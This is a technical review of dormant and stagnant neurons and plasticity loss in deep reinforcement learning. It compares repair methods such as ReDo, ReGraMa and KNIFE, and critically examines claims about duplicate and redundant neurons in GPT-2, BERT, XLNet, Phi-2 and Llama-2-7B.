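In DQN, ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved scores. Performance collapsed at high replay ratios without ReDo, but agents that used it did better at higher ratios than at the default. Sokar and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a larger network, calculated targets from three steps of reward instead of one, or switched to DrQ(ε).

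Another experiment compared agents that had the same number of gradient updates but different amounts of experience. With ReDo, an agent trained for 2.5 million frames at a replay ratio of 1 scored almost as well as one trained for 10 million frames at a replay ratio of 0.25. Ordinary DQN did noticeably worse with less experience.

The main alternatives to ReDo were weight decay and periodic resets, in which the algorithm reinitializes one whole layer. Across 17 Atari games at a replay ratio of 1, the two performed about equally well and ReDo beat both. According to a blog post by Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, ReDo also avoids the drop in performance that follows each reset. This makes sense, because resetting a whole layer discards useful neurons along with dormant ones.

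The comparison is probably slightly biased towards ReDo. The researchers tried three recycling intervals and three thresholds for ReDo, which allows nine combinations, but only four settings each for resets and weight decay. They tuned on five of the 17 games they later used for the comparison. This is fairly common and seems unlikely to explain ReDo's whole lead, but it makes the size of that lead less certain.

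With SAC, however, ReDo neither improved nor harmed performance on the simulated robots, while resets and weight decay lowered it in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suggest that the networks were so large for these tasks that losing some neurons didn't matter. To test this, they trained smaller networks to control a four-legged robot called Ant.

| Width of SAC's networks | Final return, SAC | Final return, SAC with ReDo |
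|---|---|---|
| Half | 3,964 ± 953 | 4,472 ± 648 |
| A quarter | 2,016 ± 102 | 2,114 ± 212 |

ReDo's average is higher at both widths, by about 13% at half width and 5% for the smallest networks. With five runs per setting and this much variation, both differences could easily be chance. If ReDo didn't help the full-sized networks because they had spare capacity, we would expect it to help the smallest networks most, but the gain was larger at half width.

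### Dormancy in other agents

Other researchers have since found growing dormancy in agents trained with PPO, which learns from recent experience rather than a large replay buffer. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PPO to choose the quality of streamed video as bandwidth changed. A substantial share of neurons became dormant in both the policy network, which chooses actions, and the value network, and most of these neurons never recovered.

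*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained PPO to fly a simulated aerial robot for 20 million steps and changed the wind every 2 million. The number of dormant units increased in the standard agent, and the paper attributes the agent's declining performance to them. An L2 penalty on the weights helped the agent keep performing well. These studies show that dormancy can grow without a large replay buffer, but they don't repeat the Atari experiments.

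Network design also matters. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that dormancy rose in the critics of large networks late in training, but that similarly sized networks with many connections removed largely avoided the accompanying loss of plasticity. In DQN, by contrast, wider networks had about the same percentage of dormant neurons as narrower ones. The two studies used different agents and architectures, so it isn't clear whether their results conflict.

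ReDo may not work well in some newer architectures. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that ReDo was poor at finding neurons that had stopped learning in BRO-net, an architecture with skip connections and layer normalisation, and so failed to restore the agent's ability to learn. Looking for low dormancy scores can miss such neurons, because a neuron may be active and still barely learn.

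### Dormancy when several agents learn together

In cooperative multi-agent learning, each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions. A mixing network combines these estimates into one value for the whole team. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization*, Qin, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured dormancy in two such systems, QMIX and QPLEX, during training on battles in the video game StarCraft.

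Most of the dormant neurons were in the mixing network, where dormancy started high and kept growing. It stayed low in the agents' own networks. The percentage of dormant neurons was higher in battles with more agents, but the three battles (with 3, 10 and 27 agents) also differed in other ways, so the number of agents may not be the only reason.

Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of changing targets more directly. They varied how often QMIX refreshed the target copy of its mixing network, from every 10 to every 1,000 units of training, and kept the rest of the method the same. More frequent refreshes led to more dormant neurons. This test avoids the main problem with the replay-ratio experiment, which also changed the number of updates.

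Qin and colleagues then noticed that a few neurons in the mixing network were extremely active. They call a neuron over-active if its score is at least 3, meaning it is at least three times as active as the layer's average. As dormancy increased, over-active neurons accounted for a growing share of the layer's total activity, and Qin and colleagues suspect that these neurons help cause dormancy.

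Some of this link could come from how the score is calculated. The scores in a layer always average 1, so those in the 64-neuron layer add up to 64. If four neurons produced 95% of the activity, the other 60 would share a total score of 3.2, or about 0.05 each. Most of them would count as dormant at the threshold of 0.1, even if their activations hadn't changed. Counting only completely silent neurons, as Sokar and colleagues did in their first experiments, avoids this problem.

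ReDo worked less well in QMIX, where many of the neurons it recycled soon became dormant again. Qin and colleagues also prove that ReDo can change which joint action the team prefers. A neuron below a positive dormancy threshold may still contribute a little, and removing that contribution can reverse a close decision.

Qin and colleagues' alternative, ReBorn, spreads an over-active neuron's weights over several randomly chosen dormant ones. Each recipient gets the neuron's incoming weights and bias, multiplied by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, and a share of its outgoing weights. In a ReLU layer, this would by design turn dormant neurons into duplicates, since their activations would be proportional. They report that ReBorn outperformed both ReDo and periodic resets in their tests.

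Later work by some of the same researchers treats dormancy as less important. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, looked for neurons whose gradients were small relative to their weights. In QMIX's mixing network, the share of these neurons changed differently from the share of dormant ones, and recycling methods such as ReDo didn't fix them.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

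No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted dormant neurons inside a language model during standard reinforcement learning. Some papers on this kind of training discuss plasticity without measuring dormancy. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) mentions the loss of plasticity as background, but focuses on how learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) uses "plasticity" to mean the part of the training loss that promotes higher reward.

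The closest measurement is in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to rewrite prompts for an image generator. Their method, GFlowNets, is related to reinforcement learning but trains the model to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of always aiming for the highest reward. The percentage of dormant neurons rose steadily during training while the prompts became increasingly alike.

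However, Yun and colleagues say they counted dormant neurons in the "flow model", which appears to be a separate network that takes GPT-2's final representation of a prompt and returns a single number. The result therefore probably doesn't describe GPT-2's own neurons. The flow model has a similar role to a value network, and it also learns partly from its own estimates, because the loss compares its outputs at consecutive tokens.

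Reinitializing the flow network's last layer every 2,000 steps kept dormancy much lower. On one set of prompts, the average reward was 0.88 with these resets and 0.70 without them, and a measure of the prompts' diversity was 0.32 with them and 0.27 without. On another set, the differences were smaller (0.88 and 0.81 for reward, 0.32 and 0.31 for diversity). Since the resets replace a whole layer, they could have helped for reasons other than dormancy.

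The Atari results are a poor guide to language models. GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, compares several answers to the same question instead of using a value network, so it lacks the moving value targets that seem to cause most of the dormancy in DQN. Its training signal still changes as the model's answers improve, which might be enough to make some neurons dormant. Researchers could check by calculating dormancy scores on the same text before and after this training, but models with SiLU would need a threshold above zero because their neurons almost never output exactly zero.

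## Do dormant neurons cause the loss of the ability to learn?

Dormant neurons can make a network worse at learning, but they are only one of several causes. Resetting them often helps simple ReLU networks that learn one task after another. It helps much less in networks with normalisation and skip connections, and some networks stop learning well even though nearly all their neurons are active.

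This decline is called loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity learns a new task more slowly or less well than a freshly initialized network would. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

### How to test the claim

The causal claim is that as neurons go dormant, too few active ones are left to adapt to new targets. An experiment to test this would ideally change only the number of dormant neurons. Resetting dormant neurons, as ReDo does, comes close, but it also adds new random weights and changes the overall size of the weights. Some versions also clear the optimizer's running averages. If the network then learns better, any of these changes could be the reason.

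Another useful test would compare the old network with a smaller fresh one. Suppose a quarter of the old network's neurons are dead. If it learns a new task as well as a fresh network three-quarters as wide, the dead neurons are probably the only problem. If it does worse, something is also wrong with the neurons that still work.

If a network loses its ability to learn while few of its neurons are dormant, there must be another cause. Dormancy also wasn't limiting learning if the number of dormant neurons falls and the network doesn't learn any better.

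### Evidence from continual learning

In continual learning, one network learns a long series of tasks without being reinitialized between them. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a network to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart, then another two, and so on. It reached 89% accuracy on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model.

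In another test, a network classified handwritten digits whose pixels the researchers had shuffled differently for each task. Its accuracy on new tasks fell, and with one learning rate up to a quarter of its neurons died over 800 tasks. But its weights also grew, and the effective rank of its activations fell. Since all three changes accompanied the loss of plasticity, this test can't show which of them caused it.

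These measures can also affect one another. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that weight decay shrinks the weights of dormant neurons unopposed, so in networks with the same architecture and penalty, the average weight size partly depends on how many neurons are still active.

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* provides a more direct test. The researchers trained a plain ReLU network on CIFAR-100 and added a new class every 15 passes through the data. Accuracy fell during training, although some decline would be expected because the network had more classes to tell apart. Resetting the dormant neurons whenever a new class was added improved accuracy. This is good evidence that dormancy contributed to the decline, although the new random weights from the reset could also have helped.

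### How continual backpropagation works

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful neurons at a time. It keeps a running estimate of each neuron's utility:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · (|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

Here h is the neuron's activation and a₁, a₂ and so on are its outgoing weights. At each step, the algorithm replaces a tiny fraction of the eligible neurons, starting with those of lowest utility. With a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 and a layer of 1,000 eligible neurons, it replaces one neuron every ten steps. The new neuron's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are zero. The algorithm exempts it from replacement for a while because its utility starts out as the lowest in the layer.

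Utility and dormancy can rank neurons differently. Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 2 and outgoing weights whose absolute values sum to 0.01, while neuron B has an average activation of 0.05 and outgoing weights whose absolute values sum to 4. Their utilities are 0.02 and 0.2. ReDo would reset B before A, but continual backpropagation would replace A first, which has less effect on the next layer. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, its utility stays the same but its dormancy score changes.

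However, utility can miss two kinds of redundancy described earlier. Both neurons in a duplicate pair can have high utility, even though one would be enough. A constant neuron can also have high utility, but the version of utility in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* avoids this.

Conversely, the algorithm could replace a neuron that detects a rare but useful pattern, because the neuron's utility falls by 99% after about 460 steps without firing.

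Continual backpropagation kept networks learning well over thousands of tasks. This shows that replacing neurons can preserve plasticity, but not that dormancy caused its loss, because the algorithm also replaces active neurons that have little influence. It prevented neuron death, but it also kept the weights small and the effective rank high.

### Networks that lose plasticity without many dormant neurons

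Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that plasticity loss often occurs without saturated neurons. Saturated neurons are stuck on a flat part of their activation function, as dead ReLU neurons are. The paper instead connects plasticity loss to changes in the curvature of the loss function, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

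High curvature limits the learning rate. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate is above 2/c. If the curvature in the steepest direction rises from 10 to 1,000, the highest usable learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.002. Learning then becomes a hundred times slower in directions where the curvature hasn't changed, even if every neuron is active.

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, including growing weights and shifting pre-activations. They found that fixing only one of them wasn't always enough, but that layer normalisation and weight decay worked very well together.

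Shifts in pre-activations can kill ReLU neurons, but they can also do harm without making any neurons dormant. If a neuron's pre-activation drifts up until it is always positive, the ReLU passes it through unchanged, so the neuron is effectively linear. The neuron may have a high activity score even though the network has lost some of its ability to represent nonlinear functions.

Growing weights can slow learning in networks with normalisation layers. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes this as a falling effective learning rate. Suppose training triples the weights that feed into a normalisation layer. Normalisation cancels the change, so all later activations and their dormancy scores stay the same. But the gradient for those weights is a third as large and the weights are three times as large, so a plain gradient step changes their direction by only a ninth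 as much.

Kastner and colleagues propose another cause, anisotropy, which means that a weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts, called singular values, also multiply the gradient on its way back to earlier layers. If they are 10 and 0.01, a gradient with a component of 1 in each direction reaches the previous layer with components of 10 and 0.01. The earlier layers therefore receive very little learning signal from a new task that depends on the second direction.

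When they trained an image classifier on a series of tasks with random labels, condition numbers grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. To test whether this slows learning, they created new networks with a chosen number of large singular values and the rest tiny, keeping the overall size of the weights constant. Networks with fewer large singular values needed more steps to fit a set of handwritten digits.

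This manipulation might also have silenced some neurons. When only one singular value is large, all the pre-activations in a layer are nearly multiples of the same number, so some could be negative on every image. But Kastner and colleagues also prove a similar result for a two-layer network with no activation function, where neurons cannot die because there is no flat part to get stuck on. If a new task depends on the weakest directions, the minimum learning time grows with the logarithm of the condition number, so plasticity can fall without any neuron dying.

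Dormancy is sometimes a consequence of another problem. After a task changes, Adam's running averages still reflect the old task, and the oversized steps described earlier can kill ReLU neurons. Those dead neurons may make learning harder, but preventing them requires fixing the optimizer or making the task change more gradually. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss was less of a problem when tasks changed gradually.

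Wu and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a series of fitting problems. They suggest, on theoretical grounds, that a network can lose plasticity because the weights carried over from the last problem, unlike random weights, may not let it change its output on one input without also changing its outputs on others. Dead neurons can contribute to this, but so could duplicate neurons, which some researchers have proposed as a separate cause of plasticity loss.

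### Three other ways to find neurons that have stopped learning

The dormancy score measures how active a neuron is, but plasticity depends on how much the neuron can change. Researchers have proposed three measures that use gradients.

GraMa, from *Measure gradients, not activations!*, replaces the activation in the dormancy score with the size of the gradient:

GraMa score = (neuron's mean gradient size) / (layer's average gradient size)

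A neuron counts as inactive if its score is at or below a threshold, often 0.01. ReGraMa resets these neurons the same way ReDo resets dormant ones.

The researchers' formula for GraMa uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's activation, which seems to be a mistake. A dead neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.5 can have a large gradient of this kind, because changing its activation would change the loss. Their proof that GraMa identifies dead ReLU neurons holds only if the gradient also passes through the ReLU. The measure works as they describe if it uses the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights.

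*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a neuron silent if both its activation and its gradient are small. Its dormancy score must be at most 0.5, and the average absolute gradient for its incoming weights must be at most 0.05. The gradient is taken of the network's output instead of the loss, so it measures whether changing those weights would change the output, even when the network is making no errors. ReSiN, the paper's repair method, resets only silent neurons.

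Liu and colleagues divide the length of the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights by the length of those weights, and average this ratio over time. They count a neuron as stagnant if its average is less than a quarter of the layer's average.

All three measures agree with the dormancy score about dead ReLU neurons, but they disagree about others:

| ReLU neuron | Dormant | Inactive (GraMa) | Silent | Stagnant |
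|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fires strongly, outgoing weights of zero | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fires weakly, small incoming weights, large gradient | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fires strongly, average gradient, huge incoming weights | No | No | No | Yes |

The second neuron's outgoing weights can still learn, so the neuron isn't really stuck. A neuron is in this state immediately after ReDo or ReGraMa resets it.

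Gradient measures also have a version of the rescaling problem. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the gradient for the incoming weights becomes a tenth as large, and its ratio to those weights a hundredth as large, so a healthy neuron could count as inactive or stagnant. Its incoming weights would learn more slowly under plain gradient descent, but its outgoing weights would get a gradient ten times as large.

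A small gradient also doesn't prove that a neuron is stuck. Adam can still give the neuron a large update, or the gradient may be small because the neuron has already learned a useful feature.

### Does ReGraMa work better than ReDo?

In the plain ReLU network trained on CIFAR-100, ReDo and ReGraMa gave similar improvements. *Measure gradients, not activations!* found a much larger difference between the two methods in BRO-net, the architecture with skip connections and layer normalisation. On a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk, ReDo missed neurons with small gradients and reset many with large ones.

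The researchers then compared several repair methods on four simulated control tasks. The scores below are averages of three runs, scaled so that BRO-net without a repair method scores 1.00.

| Method | Humanoid Stand | Humanoid Run | Dog Stand | Dog Walk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGraMa | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Continual backpropagation | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
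| ReDo | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

ReDo made no difference on average, which suggests that dormancy wasn't limiting BRO-net on most of these tasks. ReGraMa did best overall, but continual backpropagation was very slightly ahead on Dog Walk, so the researchers are wrong to say that ReGraMa consistently outperformed every other method. With three runs per method, the gap between those two could be due to chance on several tasks.

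The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of which neurons are reset. ReGraMa's official code resets the adjustable parameters of the layer normalisation too, and the researchers say that this improved performance. ReDo's poor results probably aren't due to its threshold. The researchers set it to 0.02, well below the 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues preferred, but ReGraMa also did better on another task across thresholds from 0 to 0.1.

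Other results support the idea that small gradients matter. Of 1,000 neurons tracked because they had low GraMa scores early in training, none later rose above the threshold. In a test that varied how many low-scoring neurons ReGraMa reset, agents with more inactive neurons performed worse. But GraMa isn't a complete measure of plasticity either. In an agent with tanh neurons, ReGraMa outperformed ReDo even though the share of inactive neurons kept rising.

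### Does resetting only silent neurons help?

*Silent Neuron Theory* tested ReSiN on its video-streaming agent while bandwidth switched between high and low. The average viewing-quality score was 0.504 with ReSiN, 0.406 with resets based on activation alone, and 0.181 without resets. ReSiN left more dormant neurons than the activation-based method but scored higher, so the number of dormant neurons was a poor guide to performance. Each method had only two training runs.

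The same paper reports a more revealing test on real bandwidth recordings:

| Neurons reset | Average viewing quality | Dormant neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 ± 0.046 | 16.9% |
| Low activation | 0.877 ± 0.045 | 5.8% |
| Low gradient | 0.854 ± 0.044 | 14.8% |
| Low activation and low gradient | 0.891 ± 0.048 | 8.1% |

Resetting neurons with low activation removed about two-thirds of the dormancy, but viewing quality barely changed. This is close to the ideal test of whether dormancy causes the loss of the ability to learn, and dormancy doesn't seem to have limited performance here. The results aren't strong evidence that ReSiN works better, though, because all the intervals overlap. The test also seems to use one training run per method, and bandwidth may not have changed enough for plasticity to matter much.

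*PRIME* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to three simulated drones that provide emergency phone coverage and share one policy network. In one layer of that network, about 45% of neurons were dormant, but only about 17% had small gradients. So at least 28% of the layer's neurons were dormant but still getting a noticeable learning signal, and resetting them could have destroyed something useful. Because each drone fed the network different observations, between 5% and 18% of the policy network's neurons were dormant for some drones and not for others.

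These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Qiu and colleagues count a neuron as dormant if its activity is at most half the layer's average, while Sokar and colleagues used a tenth in most of their experiments with ReDo. If activity in a layer followed an exponential distribution, about 39% of neurons would fall below the half-average threshold without anything being wrong, so it's not surprising that many "dormant" neurons still had useful gradients.

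PRIME resets only neurons that are dormant and also have low gradients. It raised the average return by 24.9% over the same agent without resets and reduced dormancy from 40–45% to 10–20%. The resets helped, but they both lowered dormancy and supplied fresh weights, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from lower dormancy.

### Stagnant neurons in multi-agent learning

Liu and colleagues first showed that teams of agents can lose plasticity. Two agents learned five simple cooperative games in a row and then returned to the first. Despite ample training, their value estimates ended up less accurate than the first time. By then, the network's average gradient was close to zero and its weights were much larger.

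They then made some neurons stagnant artificially, by altering their gradients without changing what the neurons computed. The error grew with the number of neurons they altered. This is one of the few experiments that impairs learning without directly changing activity, so it shows that dormancy isn't necessary for plasticity loss. But the result is unsurprising, since blocking a neuron's updates should slow learning, and it doesn't show how much of the original loss was caused by stagnation.

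The repair method KNIFE replaces each stagnant neuron with three. The first is a frozen copy of the original, the second is a new neuron that can learn, and the third is a frozen duplicate of the second with the opposite outgoing weights. The second and third cancel each other out at first, so the network's output doesn't change. Unlike a neuron reset by ReDo, the new neuron has nonzero outgoing weights, so its incoming weights can start learning immediately. KNIFE also treats neurons with unusually large relative updates.

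On a series of changing StarCraft battles, KNIFE won more often than ReDo, ReGraMa and continual backpropagation. Because these methods differ in much more than which neurons they select, Liu and colleagues also swapped the selection rules. ReDo and ReBorn worked better when they targeted stagnant neurons, and KNIFE worked worse when it targeted dormant ones. The swaps are better evidence than the win rates that stagnation is the more useful measure in these teams. This may not hold elsewhere, since most of the stagnant neurons were in the mixing network, a component that most agents don't have.

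### How much does dormancy explain?

Dormancy probably explains a meaningful part of plasticity loss in plain ReLU networks whose targets change repeatedly and abruptly. These include the CIFAR-100 network above and the Atari agents that Sokar and colleagues studied, where resetting dormant neurons clearly improved performance. Even in these networks, it's hard to say what percentage of the loss dormancy explains, because resets change more than dormancy. Comparing the old networks with smaller, freshly initialized ones would help estimate it.

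Dormancy seems to explain much less of the loss of plasticity in networks with normalisation and skip connections. Layer normalisation makes it harder for pre-activations to drift until neurons die, but weight growth can still slow learning. *Load Balancing Neurons* compared methods on a version of CIFAR-100 that adds classes over time and reports that most kept dormancy close to zero, so dormancy can't explain much of any difference in plasticity between those methods.

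For language models, there's little reason to assume that dormancy is the main cause. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that small language models lost plasticity even when the kind of data stayed the same, and that a model with 5 million parameters did so sooner than one with 27 million. Average weight size didn't fully account for the loss. A good way to test whether dormancy does would be to reset only the dormant neurons in one copy of such a model, and an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in another.

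## Do trained networks contain duplicate neurons?

Exact duplicates seem rare in trained language models, but partial copies are common. In the small models whose weights researchers have compared, many neurons respond to the same words or positions, but very few have matching weights. Researchers who claim that most neurons in a network are redundant use looser tests, such as whether other neurons carry the same information. Some partial copies may make a network more accurate.

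### Identical weights, correlated activations and recoverable information

Two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases can be merged without changing the network's output, but researchers often look for neurons with similar activations instead. They usually measure similarity with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of one neuron's variance that a linear function of the other can predict, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

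A neuron can also be predictable from several others together without closely resembling any of them. Suppose that on four inputs, neuron A has activations 1, 0, 2 and 0, neuron B has 0, 1, 0 and 2, and neuron C has 1, 1, 2 and 2. C equals A plus B, so on these inputs, adjusting the outgoing weights of A and B could fully compensate for removing C. But C's correlation with each of them is only 0.30.

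Recovering a layer's information from a tenth of its neurons does not show that any two neurons in the layer are duplicates.

### Neurons in GPT-2 that respond to the same feature

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear after retraining a model from different random weights, using five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated each neuron in one version with every neuron in the other four, and averaged the highest correlation from each of the four. They then subtracted the average that random mixtures of neurons would get, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

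About 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and about 4% in GPT-2 small were universal, meaning that they matched neurons in other models. These percentages don't measure duplication within one model.

Gurnee and colleagues examined the universal neurons of a single model and were surprised by how many seemed to be duplicates. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word, and these neurons often have several near-duplicates. The researchers also found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the text.

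They then looked for each neuron's closest match by incoming weights, and separately by outgoing weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Very few neurons were literal duplicates, although universal neurons had much closer matches than others. If anything, this test is lenient, because two neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction but differ in length would score 1, even though GPT-2's GELU activation function would keep their activations from being proportional.

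The beginning-of-sequence neurons can have similar activations even when their weights differ. Each position in GPT-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so a marker in the first position always produces the same vector at a given layer. A neuron responds to the marker as long as its incoming weights give a large weighted sum for that vector. In GPT-2 medium the vector has 1,024 coordinates, so the weights can differ in the 1,023 directions perpendicular to it without changing that sum.

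A shared response to one token can also produce a high correlation. Suppose two neurons vary independently on ordinary tokens, each with a variance of 1, but both output 100 on a marker token that appears once per 1,000 tokens. Their correlation over the whole dataset is about 0.91, even though they are independent on the other 99.9% of tokens.

### Why would a model have several neurons for one feature?

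Gurnee and colleagues ask why a model would use several neurons for a feature when one neuron with larger outgoing weights would do. They offer five possible explanations:

1. Weight decay rewards spreading a computation over several neurons.
2. Dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, rewards having backups. (These models apply it to the layer's output, not to individual neurons, which makes this less likely.)
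3. Some of the neurons are leftovers that were useful earlier in training.
4. The neurons agree on a common feature, but each also responds to a different set of rarer ones.
5. The neurons estimate the same thing with partly independent errors, so together they are more accurate than one.

They argue that the scarcity of literal duplicates supports the last two. The scarcity does count against weight decay, since the simplest way to spread a computation is to give several neurons the same incoming weights. But it doesn't rule out leftover neurons, which needn't have matching weights.

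There is some direct evidence that near-duplicates differ on particular inputs. A common word such as "on" can be four different tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. Gurnee and colleagues found near-duplicates that responded differently to these variants, so deleting one of them would lose information that the others don't carry.

The evidence for independent errors comes from neurons near the end of the model. Several lower the probability of the same group of tokens, such as years, while others raise it. The neurons that lower it fire far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the group's combined output gives a better-calibrated estimate. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure whether the neurons' errors are independent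 or whether removing some of the neurons makes predictions worse.

### Correlated neurons in Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B

In their work on quantization, Singh and Sajjad measured redundancy in larger models by counting pairs of neurons in the same layer with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8. They used the first, middle and last layers of each model and a set of yes/no questions.

| Model | Pairs at 16 bits | Pairs at 8 bits | Pairs at 4 bits |
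|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

These are small shares of all possible pairs. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, which makes about 182 million pairs in three layers, and roughly 0.01% of those pairs were highly correlated. Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons per layer, and its share was about 0.6%.

The same number of pairs can involve very different numbers of neurons. In Phi-2, a single cluster of about 1,350 neurons, all correlated with one another, would be enough to produce the whole count, and most neurons would then have no close match. The count would be the same if every neuron had about 59 close partners.

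Nearly dead neurons may account for much of the difference between the models. Correlation ignores the size of the activations, so two almost silent neurons can count as redundant if their tiny outputs rise and fall together. Singh and Sajjad counted 21.5% of Phi-2's first-layer neurons as dead, which is about 2,200 neurons, or 2.4 million pairs. If just over a third of these pairs were correlated, they would account for all of Phi-2's correlated pairs. Repeating the count without the nearly dead neurons would show how much of the difference they explain.

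The prompts could also have raised the counts. The examples Singh and Sajjad print all start with the same six-word instruction. Both models process text from left to right, so each neuron's activations on those words are the same for every question. If the counts include those activations, two neurons that respond strongly to one of the words could appear highly correlated, like the beginning-of-sequence neurons in GPT-2.

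Singh and Sajjad expected quantization to increase redundancy, because rounding can make slightly different values equal. The number of redundant pairs rose by 8–11% in Llama-2-7B but fell by 14–17% in Phi-2. Rounding should leave identical weights identical, so the drop in Phi-2 probably means that many of its pairs were only partial matches close to the threshold.

### What "85% redundant" means in BERT and XLNet

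*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) reports much higher figures for two older language models, concluding that 85% of neurons are redundant in BERT and 92% in XLNet. But the paper counts the coordinates of each layer's output vector as neurons, not the feed-forward neurons. There are 768 coordinates at each of 13 levels, or 9,984 in total.

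Many of these units should be similar, because skip connections carry the vector from one layer to the next, so the same coordinate often has similar values in neighbouring layers. When Dalvi and colleagues grouped strongly correlated units, about 95% of the groups contained only units from the same layer or neighbouring ones.

To measure redundancy, they grouped units by the absolute correlation of their activations and kept one random unit from each group. They then trained a simple classifier on these units for each of 11 language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or judging whether a review is positive. If the classifier did as well as one trained on all 9,984 units, they concluded that the discarded units were redundant.

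The result depends on how similar two units must be to count as duplicates. The table shows the average share of units removed across all 11 tasks, calculated from the per-task results.

| Average correlation needed to group units | Removed, BERT | BERT's accuracy | Removed, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 88.3% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 88.3% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 88.2% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 88.2% | 85% |

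With all its units, BERT scored 88.3%. The headline figure of 85% comes from the last row, where units needed an average correlation of only 0.3 to be grouped together. At that level, one unit predicts about 9% of another's variance, so the units are far from duplicates. When the required average correlation was 0.9, fewer than a fifth of BERT's units were removable.

The 92% figure for XLNet seems to be a mistake. It averages only the four tasks that label individual words, while the accuracy beside it averages all 11. Over all 11 tasks, the figure is about 85%, the same as for BERT.

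The test withheld most units from the new classifier, but BERT itself still computed all 9,984. Singh and Sajjad cite this work as showing that language models can keep 97% of their accuracy with 10% of their neurons, which makes it sound as if the models could run without the rest.

The tasks are also much narrower than predicting text. To decide whether two questions mean the same thing, a classifier needed only 10 of BERT's 9,984 units to reach 90.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% using all of them. Most of the other units are probably irrelevant to this task rather than copies of those 10, and Dalvi and colleagues explicitly count irrelevant units as redundant when they study a single task.

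### Prunable and redundant units in image networks

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between prunable and redundant units in image classifiers. A set of units is prunable if deleting it barely changes the network's output. A unit is redundant if its activation is a linear combination of the activations of other units in its layer, as C was of A and B.

They prove that a network can have more of either type without having more of the other. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.8 to the output. A wider network can add a second unit in three ways and still compute the same function:

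| Second unit's activation | Outgoing weights | Prunable? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0.4 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated to the first | 0.4 and 0 | Yes | No |
| Same as the first | 5.2 and −4.8 | No | Yes |

In the last row, the two units contribute 10.4 and −9.6, which still add up to 0.8. Deleting the second unit would raise the output to 10.4, but merging the two into one unit with an outgoing weight of 0.4 leaves the output at 0.8. A researcher who only deletes units would therefore miss this redundancy. Comparing activations would reveal it, but would miss the useless unit in the second row.

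Casper and colleagues then trained several types of image classifier at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. To measure prunability, they counted how many random units they could delete before 20% of the network's predicted labels changed. To measure redundancy, they counted the independent patterns needed to reproduce 95% of the variance in a layer's activations, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant.

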